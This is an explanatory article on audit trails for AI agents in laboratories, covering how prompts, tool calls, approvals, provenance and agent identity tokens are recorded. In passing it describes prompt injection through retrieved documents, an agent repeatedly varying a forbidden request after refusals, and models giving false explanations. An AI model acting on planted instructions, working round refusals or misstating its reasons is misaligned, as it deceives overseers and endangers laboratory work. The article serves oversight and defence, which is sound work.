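# Audit logging of prompts, tool calls, queries and approvals in AI-assisted laboratories

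## The parts of an AI-assisted laboratory and the purpose of an audit trail

An audit trail is a complete, ordered and protected record from which a third party can reconstruct who did what, when, and on whose authority. Drug manufacturers have long had to keep such records for their laboratory data. Research laboratories have a newer reason to keep them, because AI agents now do part of the work. An agent is a language model placed in software that lets it take a series of actions towards a goal. It may read earlier results, search the literature, plan an experiment and send commands to an instrument. Some agents work in self-driving laboratories, where software chooses the experiments, automated instruments run them and the results guide the next choice. Others handle one stage of the work and leave the rest to people.

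### One request, twelve samples

Suppose a chemist has twelve reaction mixtures on a plate and wants to know which contains the most product. Most of the system described below exists at the University of Toronto, where Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues connected an agent to a liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry instrument (*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, 2026). The instrument separates a mixture into its components and then measures the masses of their molecules.

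The chemist types "measure all twelve and tell me which worked best" into a shared project room. The agent's software combines that sentence with other text, including standing instructions and retrieved documents, to form the prompt, which is the whole input to the model. *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) describes a laboratory agent whose software generates these instructions afresh, listing the available devices and tools and the parameters each task accepts. Part of the text depends on which screen the scientist has open. Two people who type the same words may therefore send the model different prompts, and a log of only the typed messages would not show the difference.

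A language model produces text, so it needs other software to do anything in a laboratory. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests with named arguments that each return a result. A common standard for these calls is the Model Context Protocol, which gives every tool a unique name and a formal description of its inputs. The model picks the tool and fills in the arguments. In *NIMO Controller*, Yoshikawa and Tamura (2026) expose every function of a self-driving laboratory to agents in this way.

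The agent's first calls will probably be queries, which are requests for information from a database, a search service or a specialised scientific model. Before changing anything in the laboratory, it might check the experiment database for the contents of each well of the plate, then search OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly papers, for likely by-products.

Measurements use up sample and instrument time, so a person has to approve them. An approval is a person's recorded permission for a stated action or a bounded set of actions, and laboratories differ in how much one approval covers. In Toronto, the researcher approves a campaign once, fixing the objective, the metric, the method, the injection volume, the number of injections and the permitted wells, and separately turns on agent execution. The agent can then measure all twelve wells without asking again. Angelopoulos and colleagues'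 agent, part of a system called EOS, runs read-only tools automatically but waits for explicit approval before any operation that changes something. The same work could therefore produce one recorded approval in Toronto and a dozen under EOS.

Once it has permission, the agent submits the first well. Software on the laboratory server checks the request against the approved limits, confirms that the sample exists and creates a measurement entry with the status "submitted". A device service on the instrument's computer reserves the instrument, compares the method with an approved list and queues the run. The vendor's chromatography software then carries out the run. When the data files reach the experiment database, a background program copies them into the project room, updates a ledger of wells and starts a new turn for the agent. The agent extracts the peaks, interprets them and chooses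 the next well. At the end, the chemist reads a ranking of the twelve mixtures.

Many laboratories would enter that ranking in an electronic laboratory notebook, the software in which researchers record plans, observations and results. In Toronto, the project room and the experiment database together serve this purpose.

### Where the records end up

By the time the chemist reads the answer, traces of the request lie in several places.

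| Component | What it holds or handles in the Toronto system | What a reader must find elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Project room | The conversation, the experimental design, campaign status, a history log | Whether the instrument did what the agent requested |
| Agent service | Conversations, tool calls, plans, the ledger of wells | Events on the instrument's computer after submission |
| Experiment database | Samples, measurements, raw files, analyses, notes, versioned plans | The conversation that led to a measurement |
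| Device service | Instrument reservations, the queue, the list of approved methods | Why the agent chose this well |
| Vendor software | The chromatography run itself | The request and the permission behind the run |

The agent service and the experiment database together produce a trace of calls, arguments and results, which is more than many systems offer. A trace is the set of event records from one agent run, in order, and each event record is one entry for an action, a decision, a refusal or a result. But the trace covers only the agent's share of the work. People prepared the plate, and a pipetting mistake would show up later as an odd chromatogram. People can also operate the instrument directly in the vendor's software. Liu and colleagues list as future work a single event log covering sample preparation, instrument use, agent choices and human interventions.

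Joining the separate logs requires something they have in common, and a shared identifier works better than timestamps from different computers. The Model Context Protocol used to provide a partial one, a session number that a client attached to each call to a server. The July 2026 version removed it, and according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), every request now stands alone and any copy of a server can answer it. The same version standardizes the names of the fields that carry a trace identifier. According to the release-candidate notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), one identifier can now follow a tool call from the application where it began, through the client and server, to whatever the server calls next.

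The identifier is lost if a program fails to forward it, and the instrument is a likely place for this to happen. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *LAP* that established standards for laboratory devices, such as SiLA 2 and OPC-UA, assume a program whose commands are fixed in advance. An agent starts from a goal and works out the commands as it goes. The protocol they propose for the link between agent and instrument has not yet been implemented or tested.

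### Audit trails, debugging logs, monitoring and provenance

Laboratories already keep several kinds of record that resemble an audit trail, and the same event can appear in all of them. The records differ in who reads them and what question those readers use them to answer.

The reader of an audit trail is an outsider, such as an investigator, an inspector or a colleague from another group. *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), guidance from the US drug regulator, FDA, defines the trail as a protected record, generated and time-stamped by the computer, from which a reader can work out how anyone created, changed or deleted electronic data. In its example, a chromatography run, the trail should include the user's name, the date and time, the integration parameters (the settings that determine where the software marks the start and end of a peak, and so how much substance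 it reports) and the details of any reprocessing. The laboratory should also document why it reprocessed the data. FDA wrote this guidance for drug manufacturing, with a human user in mind. For an AI agent, the trail must also cover prompts, tool calls and approvals, because these steps now come between the user and the run.

A debugging log helps a developer find out why a program failed or ran slowly. OpenTelemetry is a widely used standard for diagnostic records. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which is still in development, advises software makers to leave out model instructions, user messages and model outputs unless someone opts in, because such content is bulky and often sensitive. Tool arguments, tool results, query text and retrieved documents are also optional. For the twelve samples, a log with these default settings could hold twelve entries that name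 the measuring tool but omit the well, the method and the result. An investigator could do almost nothing without those details, even though a developer may not need them.

Laboratories may end up with such logs without choosing them. The Model Context Protocol is phasing out its own logging feature and directs developers to OpenTelemetry for structured records. Its tool specification recommends that client software log tool use for audit purposes but does not list what an entry should contain.

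A person on duty, or a program that can raise an alarm, uses live monitoring to check whether the work should go on. The information becomes less useful within minutes. The Toronto project room displays the state of the campaign and the instrument and has an emergency stop. The display and the stop would be useful even if nobody kept a record of them.

Provenance is the recorded chain of links from a result back to the data, actions and people that produced it. Its usual reader is a scientist asking where a number came from. For the best of the twelve mixtures, a provenance record might link the reported yield to a chromatogram, an analysis script and a well. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* that existing provenance tools mainly capture execution history and the state of the computation, and leave less explicit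 the reasoning behind an experimental decision and who was responsible for it. A reader could learn that the yield came from a second injection of the same well, but not who rejected the first injection or why.

### What people use the trail for

One use of an audit trail is to reconstruct an incident. Suppose the seventh injection used the wrong method and ruined a column. The model may have chosen the method, a colleague may have edited the approved list, or the device service may have run an old request from its queue. Each possibility leaves evidence in a different component, so the investigator needs the order of events across all of them. Changes made outside the normal route matter as much as the agent's calls. During the Toronto campaign, a researcher's request to raise the injection limit from 20 to 30 was written directly into the campaign record because the interface had no way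 to amend an approval. Anyone comparing the original approval with the later limit would need to know about that edit.

The trail also supports oversight while work is under way. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and that software show the user the call's inputs beforehand. A monitoring screen shows the instrument's current state, but a supervisor who comes back after lunch also needs the history: which wells the agent has measured, which requests the software refused, and how much of the approved budget is left.

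The third use of an audit trail is checking a scientific result, which can be necessary even when there has been no accident. Luthra and colleagues give an example from their X-ray experiments, in which one scientist worked with a team of agents. The minimum distance between measurement points was supposed to be 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed that setting. The scientist then noticed on a plot that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, and another agent corrected the code. An accurate record of the setting would still have misled a reader about the experiment. An audit trail used to check results has to include what the instrument did as well as what the software instructed it to do.

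The reasons for decisions are harder to recover afterwards than the actions taken. Luthra and colleagues cite work by Kalinin and colleagues, who reconstructed traces from atomic force microscope events but could not fully recover why the operators had made their decisions. This supports recording the reason when a decision is made, although a model's stated reason may not be its actual one.

### What changes when an agent acts

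A conventional automation script normally issues the same commands when given the same inputs, so keeping the script and its version number preserves much of the explanation for what it did. An agent can act differently each time it receives the same request. Angelopoulos and colleagues gave their agent the same request 35 times, asking it to set up a colour-mixing campaign in a simulated laboratory, and it made between 3 and 16 tool calls per run. The resulting protocol needed no correction in 33 of the runs. In one of the two failures, the agent skipped the step of fetching a beaker before mixing colours. A simple request to weigh a vial took exactly two calls in each of ten runs. The variation seems to depend on how much a request leaves open, though two tasks in one system are too little evidence for a general rule. In either case, the request alone does not establish what the agent did.

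The model can also change while its name stays the same. For this reason, the logging software in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), a framework for auditing agents, records both the model the researcher requested and the model the provider reports having used.

Agents also make many tool calls. The Toronto campaign concerned a single plate of 28 wells, and the agent made 465 tool calls in its main project room, or about 17 per well. At that rate, the chemist's one sentence about twelve samples would lead to about 200 calls. Nobody would remember that many, and few people would read them all. The single approval at the start also matters more, because most of the actions it covers will happen with no further human decision.

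Retrieved text is the least familiar difference. Whatever an agent reads becomes part of the prompt for its next step, so a paper, a web page or an instrument manual can alter what it does. This is often intentional. According to Zhu and colleagues, Coscientist, an early chemistry agent, parsed vendors' documentation as it ran to control each new instrument. A misprint in a manual could therefore become a wrong command at the bench. An attacker can also plant instructions in a document for an agent to read, a technique known as prompt injection. The Model Context Protocol specification advises client software to validate tool results before passing them to the model.

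The record may therefore include both the researcher's words and the agent's actions but not the cause of those actions. The software in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* addresses this by saving the complete context before every call to the model, so a reviewer can inspect what the model received at each step. *Autonomous Quantum Measurement with Agentic AI* (2026) focuses on control and divides the operating instructions into layers. The researcher sets the target and the bounds for the sample, and only separate plan and configuration files contain values that the instrument can execute. A general request therefore cannot silently become an instrument command, and an investigator knows which file to check for a wrong value.

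### Kinds of evidence

Whether such records are worth the effort of keeping is an empirical question that no single kind of evidence can answer. A mathematical proof can show that nobody could alter a log unnoticed, given stated assumptions about cryptographic keys and computers, but it cannot show whether the entries were true when the software wrote them. Prototype tests can measure how much a logging scheme slows the work and show whether it catches the kinds of tampering that the testers thought of.

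Controlled experiments test the usefulness of an audit trail more directly. Researchers give reviewers the same cases with and without the trace and count the errors the reviewers find. The reviewers may be software. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes audit agents that have tools to read and search a research trace but no tools to write to it. Working laboratories can provide the conditions of real use that experiments lack, such as half-recorded interventions and instruments shared by several people, but they seldom offer a comparison with the same work done without a trail.

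Inspections of regulated laboratories can show how staff neglect, switch off or work around an audit trail when they have a motive to, though inspectors do not choose their sites at random. Incident reports and legal disputes can show whether the logs existed when someone needed them and whether they determined the outcome, but only for cases that became public.

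## What each record should contain

No standard yet settles what an audit trail for a laboratory agent must contain. Researchers and standards authors have published several specifications, most of them in 2026, each listing what its designer thought an investigator would want. These specifications show what experts think but are poor evidence that the records work, since a designer can omit a field and never learn that someone needed it. Agreement between designs made for different purposes is slightly stronger evidence. The designers agree on most of the events below, but not on whether to keep the model's written reasoning.

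### Events to record

An agent's behaviour depends on its configuration, so a trace should open with the model and its version, the standing instructions, the available tools and the limits in force. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose treating prompts, search indexes, tool descriptions and safety rules as versioned assets, with a name and a time attached to every change. Their examples come from banking and medicine. A bank investigating bad mortgage advice from a chatbot has to find out which prompt template was in use when the advice was given. For the chemist with twelve reaction mixtures, the equivalent might be the version of the approved-methods list on the instrument's computer, and the laboratory would need to have kept that version to check what it contained.

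The audit trail should also include a full copy of the prompt for each model call, because the prompt grows as the agent reads results.

For each query, the checklist in *Building a Safe and Transparent Workflow*, written for clinical research, includes the full query string, the database, the date and any limits. It also includes the retrieved passages and the retrieval settings, such as how many passages the software returned, how it ranked them and which filters it applied. The passages should be saved because databases change, and the same search a month later may return a different paper. The log should also include searches that found nothing, because the agent may then have guessed.

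An action can pass through five stages, and each can go wrong separately. The agent proposes the action, software checks it against the rules, a person approves it, software sends a command, and something changes in the laboratory. A refusal ends the sequence early and leaves no mark on the sample or the instrument, so unless the software records it, nobody will later know that the agent proposed the action. A single refusal is usually a harmless mistake, but thirty in an hour may mean that someone wrote the approval badly or that the agent keeps varying a forbidden request.

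Approvals can change during a run, as the Toronto injection limit did. Each amendment should be a separate record with the old value, the new value, the person responsible and the reason, and the original approval should remain unchanged. Ojewale and colleagues also propose recording waivers, which are permissions to depart from a rule, because these decisions otherwise stay in informal documents and email.

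Access to the log should also be recorded, which is easy to overlook. A log full of unpublished results is worth stealing, and an investigator who finds a gap in it will want to know who had opened, exported or reconfigured it. Neither of the two agent-specific formats described next defines an event for reading the log.

### Proposed actions and executed commands

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, put each agent action into a single event with eight fields:

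1. **Intent:** the tool and arguments that the model proposed.
2. **Policy evaluation:** the rules that software applied, their version and their verdicts.
3. **Human approval:** whether a person authorised the action, who it was, what the approval screen showed them, and when.
4. **Execution:** the exact command that went to the tool.
5. **Effects:** the returned value, the change of state or the error.
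6. **Context provenance:** the retrieved sources and earlier tool outputs behind the action, and whether it ran in a test or a live environment.
7. **Code provenance:** fingerprints of the agent software, its tools and any add-ons.
8. **Delegation provenance:** which other agent asked for the action, and how much authority it passed on.

Each record should store intent and execution separately, even though they usually match in a run without trouble. Suppose the agent proposes an injection of 2 µL and the instrument injects 20 µL. If the log records only the 20 µL, an investigator will probably blame the model, and if it records only the 2 µL, she will blame the instrument. With both values, she can see that the number changed in between, perhaps because a program converted units or filled in a default, or because a colleague edited the request on the approval screen. A refused action has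 an intent but no execution.

Each record should have a separate field for a command's effect, because a correct command does not guarantee a correct result, as with the grid spacing in the X-ray experiment by Luthra and colleagues.

A single event with all eight fields can't be complete until the action has finished, and a chromatography run can take many minutes. If the computer crashes during the run, the log may contain nothing about an injection that used up the sample.

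*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed logging format for AI agents, avoids this by using separate records before and after an action. The first contains the decision to allow or refuse the action, and the second contains the result and the first record's identifier. Sharif's main reason is that a log entry written afterwards cannot show that anyone checked the action before it ran. The format therefore requires software to record a refusal, or a decision to refer the matter to a person, before anything happens. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, the requirement extends to every action that changes something outside the agent. Many laboratory agents may fall outside that class, but laboratories could sensibly adopt the rule for them too, since actions such as injections change something outside the agent.

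This rule is also easy to get wrong. In Sharif's own worked example, a payment agent checks a transfer against a sanctions list, and the record supposedly written before the check includes the check's duration, 145 milliseconds, which could only be known afterwards. The word "success" also has two meanings. Before an action it means permission to go ahead, and afterwards it means that the action worked, so anyone counting successful injections has to use records from only one of the two phases.

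### Three formats compared

OpenTelemetry, the diagnostic standard, is built on spans. A span is a timed record of one operation and can contain other spans. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* cover events, metrics, model calls and agent calls. According to a version history by the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.38 added tool definitions and details of tool calls, version 1.39 added the Model Context Protocol, and version 1.40 added retrieval. The history covers versions 1.37 to 1.41 and lists no new field for a person's approval.

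| What an investigator may need | Bindschaedler and colleagues | Sharif | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | No field of its own | Hash of the input, optional | Full text, if someone opts in |
| Model version | No field of its own; agent software version included | Model name optional; agent version mandatory | Name of the requested model |
| Retrieved content | Sources, with a hash of each | Covered only by hashes | Query and documents, if someone opts in |
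| Rule check | Rule, version and verdict | Decision record; rule and reasons for refusal optional | No addition in versions 1.37 to 1.41 |
| Human approval | Approver, screen shown and time | Referral to a person; human override | No addition in versions 1.37 to 1.41 |
| Proposal and execution | Separate fields | Separate records, before and after | Separate spans for the model call and the tool call |
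| Effect | Result, change of state or error | Outcome, and a hash of the response | Tool result, if someone opts in |

A laboratory could not adopt any of these formats unchanged. Bindschaedler and colleagues' format covers rules and approvals best, but it has no field for the chemist's original request or the language model's version. Sharif's seven record types include the agent's decisions and its referrals to a person, but there is no separate type for that person's ordinary approval. The optional override field is for cases where someone intervened.

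The larger problem with Sharif's format is that, to protect privacy, it bars raw inputs and outputs from the audit records and replaces them with hashes. A hash is a short code computed from data, which changes if the data change. Someone who has a copy of a prompt can use the hash to check that the copy is genuine, but cannot recover a lost prompt from it. For the twelve samples, the log would contain a hash of each well number and method in place of the values. Arguments this short might still be recoverable, since an investigator could hash every plausible combination of well, method and volume until one matched. An intruder could do the same, which weakens the privacy protection.

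Sharif allows a laboratory to keep the raw content in a separate system, linked by the record's identifier. Bindschaedler and colleagues build this separation into their design. Each event record is a small, fixed-size entry containing the time, the tool's name and a hash of the event's full content (the payload). The payload itself goes into a separate store, encrypted if required. A laboratory has good reason to treat this store as essential because it holds the scientific content.

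Event records take up little space. Sharif estimates 800 to 2,000 bytes for a record with optional fields. Two such records for each of the 465 tool calls in the Toronto campaign's main project room would take up less than 2 MB. Payloads will be much larger, particularly if the software saves the whole prompt before every call to the model.

The Sharif format and the OpenTelemetry conventions are both unfinished. Sharif submitted the format as an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The current version dates from 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027. The IETF's tracking page for the first version listed no stream, meaning that no part of the organisation had taken it up for publication. The IETF allows people to cite such drafts only as work in progress. Of the competing drafts, one at the IETF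 proposes an architecture for linking intent, delegation, authorisation and execution, and another, the IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), defines a format for records of agents' conversations.

*OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that OpenTelemetry moved its conventions for generative AI to a separate repository in June 2026, and that as of 21 August they were still in development, with no official release there. Field names can still change, as when version 1.37 replaced the field that identifies the model's provider. A laboratory that uses the conventions should therefore store the version number with each trace, or a search written next year may miss this year's records.

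### Linking events to results

Records need links to data and conclusions. Without these links, a chemist cannot tell which of several hundred tool calls bear on the sentence "well A7 worked best", even if the log is faultless.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025), a project of the Oak Ridge and Argonne national laboratories, represents these links as a graph. It extends W3C PROV, an established provenance standard with three basic classes: data, activities, and the people or software responsible for them. The added classes cover AI agents, tool executions, model calls, prompts and responses. Labelled links connect a decision to the tool execution that generated it, the tool execution to the data it used and the model call that informed it, and the model call to its prompt and response.

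Their example is a printer at Oak Ridge that builds metal parts layer by layer. For each layer, sensor data go to a supercomputer, where a physics model predicts the consequences of different control choices for the coming layers and another program scores them. An agent gives the scores to a language model, GPT-4o, and picks one of the choices. Each decision becomes an input to the next, so a mistake on layer 2 could affect the rest of the print, which may have thousands of layers.

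If the decision for layer 2 looks wrong, the investigator can follow the links back to the tool execution and then to the model call, and read the exact prompt and response. From the tool execution, the investigator can also follow links through the scores and the physics model to the sensor readings. The investigator can then follow the links forward from the decision to find later decisions that depended on it.

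Souza and colleagues demonstrated such searches on a workflow that imitated the printing process, because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. This showed that the graph can answer questions its designers chose, but did not show that it can help find the cause of a defect in a real part. Their first version recorded only the agent's name and identifier, although the design can also store its software version.

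A graph like this shows where a statement came from, but not whether the data support it. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), working at Argonne's X-ray source, build their design around that second question. In *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, they propose giving every scientific claim its own record, which contains the claim's text and points to the evidence. Another entry, the evidence binding, identifies the row or field that the agent read, the value it took and the comparison it made. A human or automatic checker then adds a verdict.

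In the worked example, an agent's draft credits a new method with a gain of 4.2 percentage points in accuracy. The log of the experiment records less improvement than that, or no improvement at all. A conventional log might bury the sentence in one model output and the evidence in a file path elsewhere. The proposed scheme keeps six short records: the experiment log, the draft, the step that extracted the claim, the claim with its link to the relevant row, the check, and the verdict "unsupported" with the claimed and actual values. A reviewer can search for unsupported claims without reading every call to the model. If someone later corrects the sentence, the old claim and its verdict stay in the log.

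The same structure can cover physical samples. Yin and colleagues point to an autonomous laboratory whose claims to have made new materials were disputed and later corrected. If such a claim were linked to the sample, the diffraction file, the reference database and the rule for deciding what counts as new, a critic could work out which of them was at fault. This is still a proposal, and Yin and colleagues have not run the comparison they suggest between reviewers who have these records and reviewers who do not. The scheme also depends on a person or program to identify which sentences are claims, and on a checker good enough to judge them.

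In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (*PLOS Biology*, 3 December), Trattner (2026) makes a much smaller request, for a short record kept during the work. Trattner observes that a researcher can satisfy a journal's disclosure rules by stating that she used AI, without explaining how it affected her decisions, and says the record would let others check those decisions. A review by the UC OSPO Network, a group of open-source offices at the University of California, provides some evidence of this gap. It covered 547 environmental science papers that used language models. The papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which methods it had suggested, or which suggestions the researchers had accepted, rejected or revised.

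Two related proposals suggest what such a record might contain. *Disclosure is not documentation* lists the task, the tool or model, the type of input, the prompt or its category, what happened to the output and how a person verified it. *TRACE* (2026) asks for the agent's consequential choices, followed by the researcher's decision and reasoning, recorded in her own name and linked to the version she examined. Linking the decision to a version is useful because accepting one draft of an analysis does not mean accepting later drafts.

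A decision record for the twelve samples might take three lines: the agent chose to rank the wells by the size of the product peak, the chemist accepted that choice, and she rejected the agent's suggestion to repeat two injections. People would read this, but they wouldn't read 200 tool calls. However, whoever writes the record decides which choices were important, and may leave out one that caused a problem. Each line should therefore link to the underlying event records.

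### The dispute over the model's reasoning

Many language models produce written reasoning before they act, and designers disagree about whether the audit trail should include it. Bindschaedler and colleagues designed their recorder to capture the proposed action but not the reasoning. They argue that reasoning text varies between providers and model versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that a provider's contract may forbid logging it.

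Some international guidance for agent developers, from July 2026, takes the opposite position and includes reasoning traces in the log. These cover how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Souza and colleagues also keep the model's whole response, and one of their example searches uses the response to explain why the agent chose a particular setting for a layer. Sharif offers an optional hash of the reasoning, which is useful only if someone has kept the text.

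The objections from Bindschaedler and colleagues mostly concern whether a laboratory is able and allowed to keep the model's reasoning text. They do not settle how much an investigator would learn from it. In one of their scenarios, a malicious instruction in a retrieved document leads to a harmful tool call several steps later. Their format would show that the agent had read the document before it acted. The reasoning might show the model repeating the instruction and basing its plan on it, which is stronger evidence of influence. The reasoning may also be the only part of the log that contains rejected plans.

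However, a model's fluent but false explanation can persuade a reader who should be checking the instrument file. Keeping the text still seems better in a research laboratory, where the reasons for an experiment are part of the science, so long as the log labels it as the model's statement and not as the cause of the action. The text can go in the payload store under tighter access rules than the rest. If a contract forbids keeping it or the provider does not supply it, the event record should include that reason. Yin and colleagues similarly require that removing access to any private payload leave evidence that the event took place, so that a reviewer can tell hidden material from missing material.

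### Ten records from a twelve-sample run

The records below are invented. The chemist (C1 in the log) has twelve mixtures of equal volume in wells A1 to A12. The table leaves out the payloads and most of the records for the other wells.

| No. | Time | Event | Main content | Points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | Prompt | C1: "measure all twelve and tell me which worked best"; model version; standing instructions, version 14 | – |
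| 2 | 09:03 | Approval | C1 permits one injection per well, A1 to A12, method M2 version 3, 2 µL each | 1 |
| 3 | 09:38 | Effect | A4 measured; instrument reports 2 µL; data file F4; product peak area 400 | 2 |
| 4 | 10:01 | Query | Search of the instrument manual for "weak signal"; returned a passage suggesting 5 µL | 1 |
| 5 | 10:02 | Proposed action | Inject A7, method M2 version 3, 5 µL | 2, 4 |
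| 6 | 10:02 | Refusal | Volume exceeds the limit in record 2; nothing sent to the instrument | 2, 5 |
| 7 | 10:09 | Amendment | C1 raises the limit for A7 only, from 2 µL to 5 µL; reason: "expect a weak peak" | 2, 6 |
| 8 | 10:10 | Executed command | Check against record 7 passed; device service sent A7, method M2 version 3, 5 µL | 5, 7 |
| 9 | 10:18 | Effect | A7 measured; instrument reports 5 µL; data file F7; product peak area 600 | 8 |
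| 10 | 11:05 | Claim | "A7 worked best"; evidence: peak areas, F7 = 600, F4 = 400, all others lower | 3, 9 |

An investigator might first ask why a 5 µL injection was run when the approval was for 2 µL. She starts at the executed command, record 8, which refers to the proposal and the amendment. The software refused the agent's first request, so the limit worked. Seven minutes later the chemist raised the limit for well A7 only and gave a reason. If the software had overwritten the approval, the log would show a 5 µL limit for A7 with no sign of the change. Record 4 shows that the agent retrieved the manual's advice a minute before making its proposal, so the 5 µL figure may have come from there. The timing doesn't prove this, but the model's written reasoning might help if the laboratory kept it.

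Her second question is whether A7 worked best. Record 10 leads back to two measurements with different injection volumes. Within the detector's normal range, peak area is proportional to the amount injected, so she divides each area by its volume. A7 gives 600 ÷ 5 = 120 per microlitre, and A4 gives 400 ÷ 2 = 200. The other ten wells had smaller peaks than A4 at the same 2 µL, so A4 contains the most product and the agent's answer is wrong. The chemist had authorised the injection and the instrument had carried it out correctly, but the agent's mistake was to compare the raw areas. If the records had contained only hashes of the arguments and results, the investigator could have answered much of the first question but not the second, because she would have had no volumes or peak areas.

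## Linking records to people, agents and approvals

The log of the twelve-sample run identifies the chemist as C1, but not the agent that proposed the 5 µL injection or the account used to send the command to the instrument. One name would be enough for a person working alone at one machine. When an agent does the work, a single injection can involve five identities, and an investigator may need any of them.

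| Identity | Entry for the injection of well A7 | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | C1 | Whose goal the agent was pursuing |
| Agent run | Instrument agent, run 52 | Which trace contains the proposal |
| Software and model | Version of each | Whether an update came before a change in behaviour |
| Service account | `lcms-service` | Which route the command took |
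| Approver | C1 | Who accepted the risk |

The requester and the approver need separate fields even when they are the same person, as here, because the repeated name shows that nobody else checked the change. Records also need the run number because two chemists may use the same agent at once. Sharif requires every record to include a lasting identifier for the agent, its software version and a session number, but none of the format's mandatory fields identifies a person.

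Some runs have no obvious requester, such as a calibration that an agent starts every night. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, recommends that every agent have a named sponsor. In his invented example, a purchasing agent with no sponsor and a borrowed account changes suppliers' bank details, and the investigators have only scattered chat and tool logs. For scheduled runs, a laboratory could enter the sponsor's name in the requester field and label that person as the sponsor.

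### How shared accounts hide who acted

A service account belongs to a program, not a person. Suppose C1 and a colleague, C2, each ask the agent for a measurement at 10:10, while a technician starts a third run by hand. If all three runs reach the vendor's software through a login called "lab", its log will show three runs by "lab". The device service's log may distinguish the agent's two runs from the technician's, but if the agent used one service account for both chemists, it cannot distinguish C1's run from C2's. Shared logins predate agents, and inspectors also find them in drug laboratories.

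An old instrument may offer only one login, and replacing it just to improve the log would be expensive. It would be cheaper to have the device service record all five identities before it sends the command, and put the event number in the run's name or comment field. The vendor's log would still list the user as "lab", but a reader could use the event number to match a run to its full record. Runs without an event number would be those that people had started directly.

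The same confusion arises when a researcher runs an agent on her own computer under her own account. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of NIST, the US standards agency, warns that such an agent can impersonate its user and has all of her access. This weakens non-repudiation, which means that a person cannot credibly deny an action recorded in her name. The researcher can always say that the agent took the action, and the log cannot show whether it did.

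### Credentials that name both the person and the agent

The usual remedy is a credential that contains both identities. OAuth is a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to another without sharing a password. The program presents a token, a small, usually signed file that describes what its holder may do. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can trade one token for another. It distinguishes impersonation, in which the receiving service cannot tell the agent from the chemist, from delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity and the token shows that it is acting for her.

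For the injection of well A7, a delegated exchange would work like this:

1. The chemist signs in, and the laboratory's authorization server issues a token with her as its subject. A field called `may_act` can name the agent that is allowed to act for her.
2. The agent obtains a separate token for its own identity.
3. The agent's software sends both tokens to the server, hers as the "subject token" and its own as the "actor token". It also names the service it wants to reach and the permission it wants.
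4. The server validates both tokens, applies the laboratory's rules and issues a new, short-lived token that contains both identities.
5. The device service checks the new token, decides whether to accept the command and copies both identities into the event record.

A second agent may take part, for example if a planning agent passes the job to an instrument agent. Each exchange can then add a layer, with the current actor on the outside and earlier ones nested within it. The main fields of the final token might be:

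```
{
  "sub": "C1",
  "act": {
    "sub": "instrument-agent-run-52",
    "act": { "sub": "planning-agent-run-17" }
  },
  "aud": "device-service",
  "scope": "measure",
  "exp": 1796119860
}
```

Here `sub` is the person represented, `act` is the software acting for her, `aud` is the service that should accept the token, and `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since 1970. Under the standard, the device service must base its decision only on the outer fields and the current actor, so the planning agent's name is only informational. A laboratory that wants to bar a planning agent must therefore do so at the authorization server, when that agent asks for a token or tries to pass one on.

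A laboratory can adopt this standard and still produce misleading logs, because the actor token is optional. If the agent sends only the chemist's token, the server has no second identity to include and can issue only an impersonation token, so the device service will record that C1 made the injection herself. Even if the agent sends both tokens, the server's settings determine whether the new token names both the chemist and the agent. An auditor should inspect a real token from the laboratory rather than rely on a statement that it uses token exchange.

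A token can also grant broader permissions than anyone intended. If a request lists several permissions and several services, the resulting token covers every combination. For example, an agent may need to measure on one instrument and edit methods on another. A single token for both jobs would also let it edit methods on the first instrument and measure on the second, so two separate requests are safer.

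The standard also allows incompatible records. McGuinness (2026) observes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft from April, that existing specifications represent delegated actors inconsistently across token types. The draft would keep separate identifiers for the registered software, the person who gave the authority and the actor using it. It would also add a field for the type of actor, so that a program reading the log could tell an agent from a person without guessing from the name.

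None of this helps if someone steals the token. Anyone who holds an ordinary "bearer" token can use it, and the log will then attribute their actions to the wrong agent. NIST recommends short-lived tokens with narrow permissions, and points to methods that require the sender to prove possession of a matching cryptographic key. The post also lists logs among the places where people leave credentials unprotected. An audit trail should therefore store a token's identifier and contents, but never a working copy of the token.

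### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST has not yet issued a standard or a finished guide for agent identity. In February 2026 its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which outlines a possible demonstration project. The NCCoE asks readers what information an agent's identity must include, whether that identity should last beyond a single task, and how to tie an agent's actions back to a person's authorization. The paper's candidates include OAuth; SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities; and SCIM, which automates creating and removing accounts.

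The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the announcement of a November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The August post drew on those responses and argued that each agent should have its own identifier and credentials, bound to the user or system operating it. In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October.

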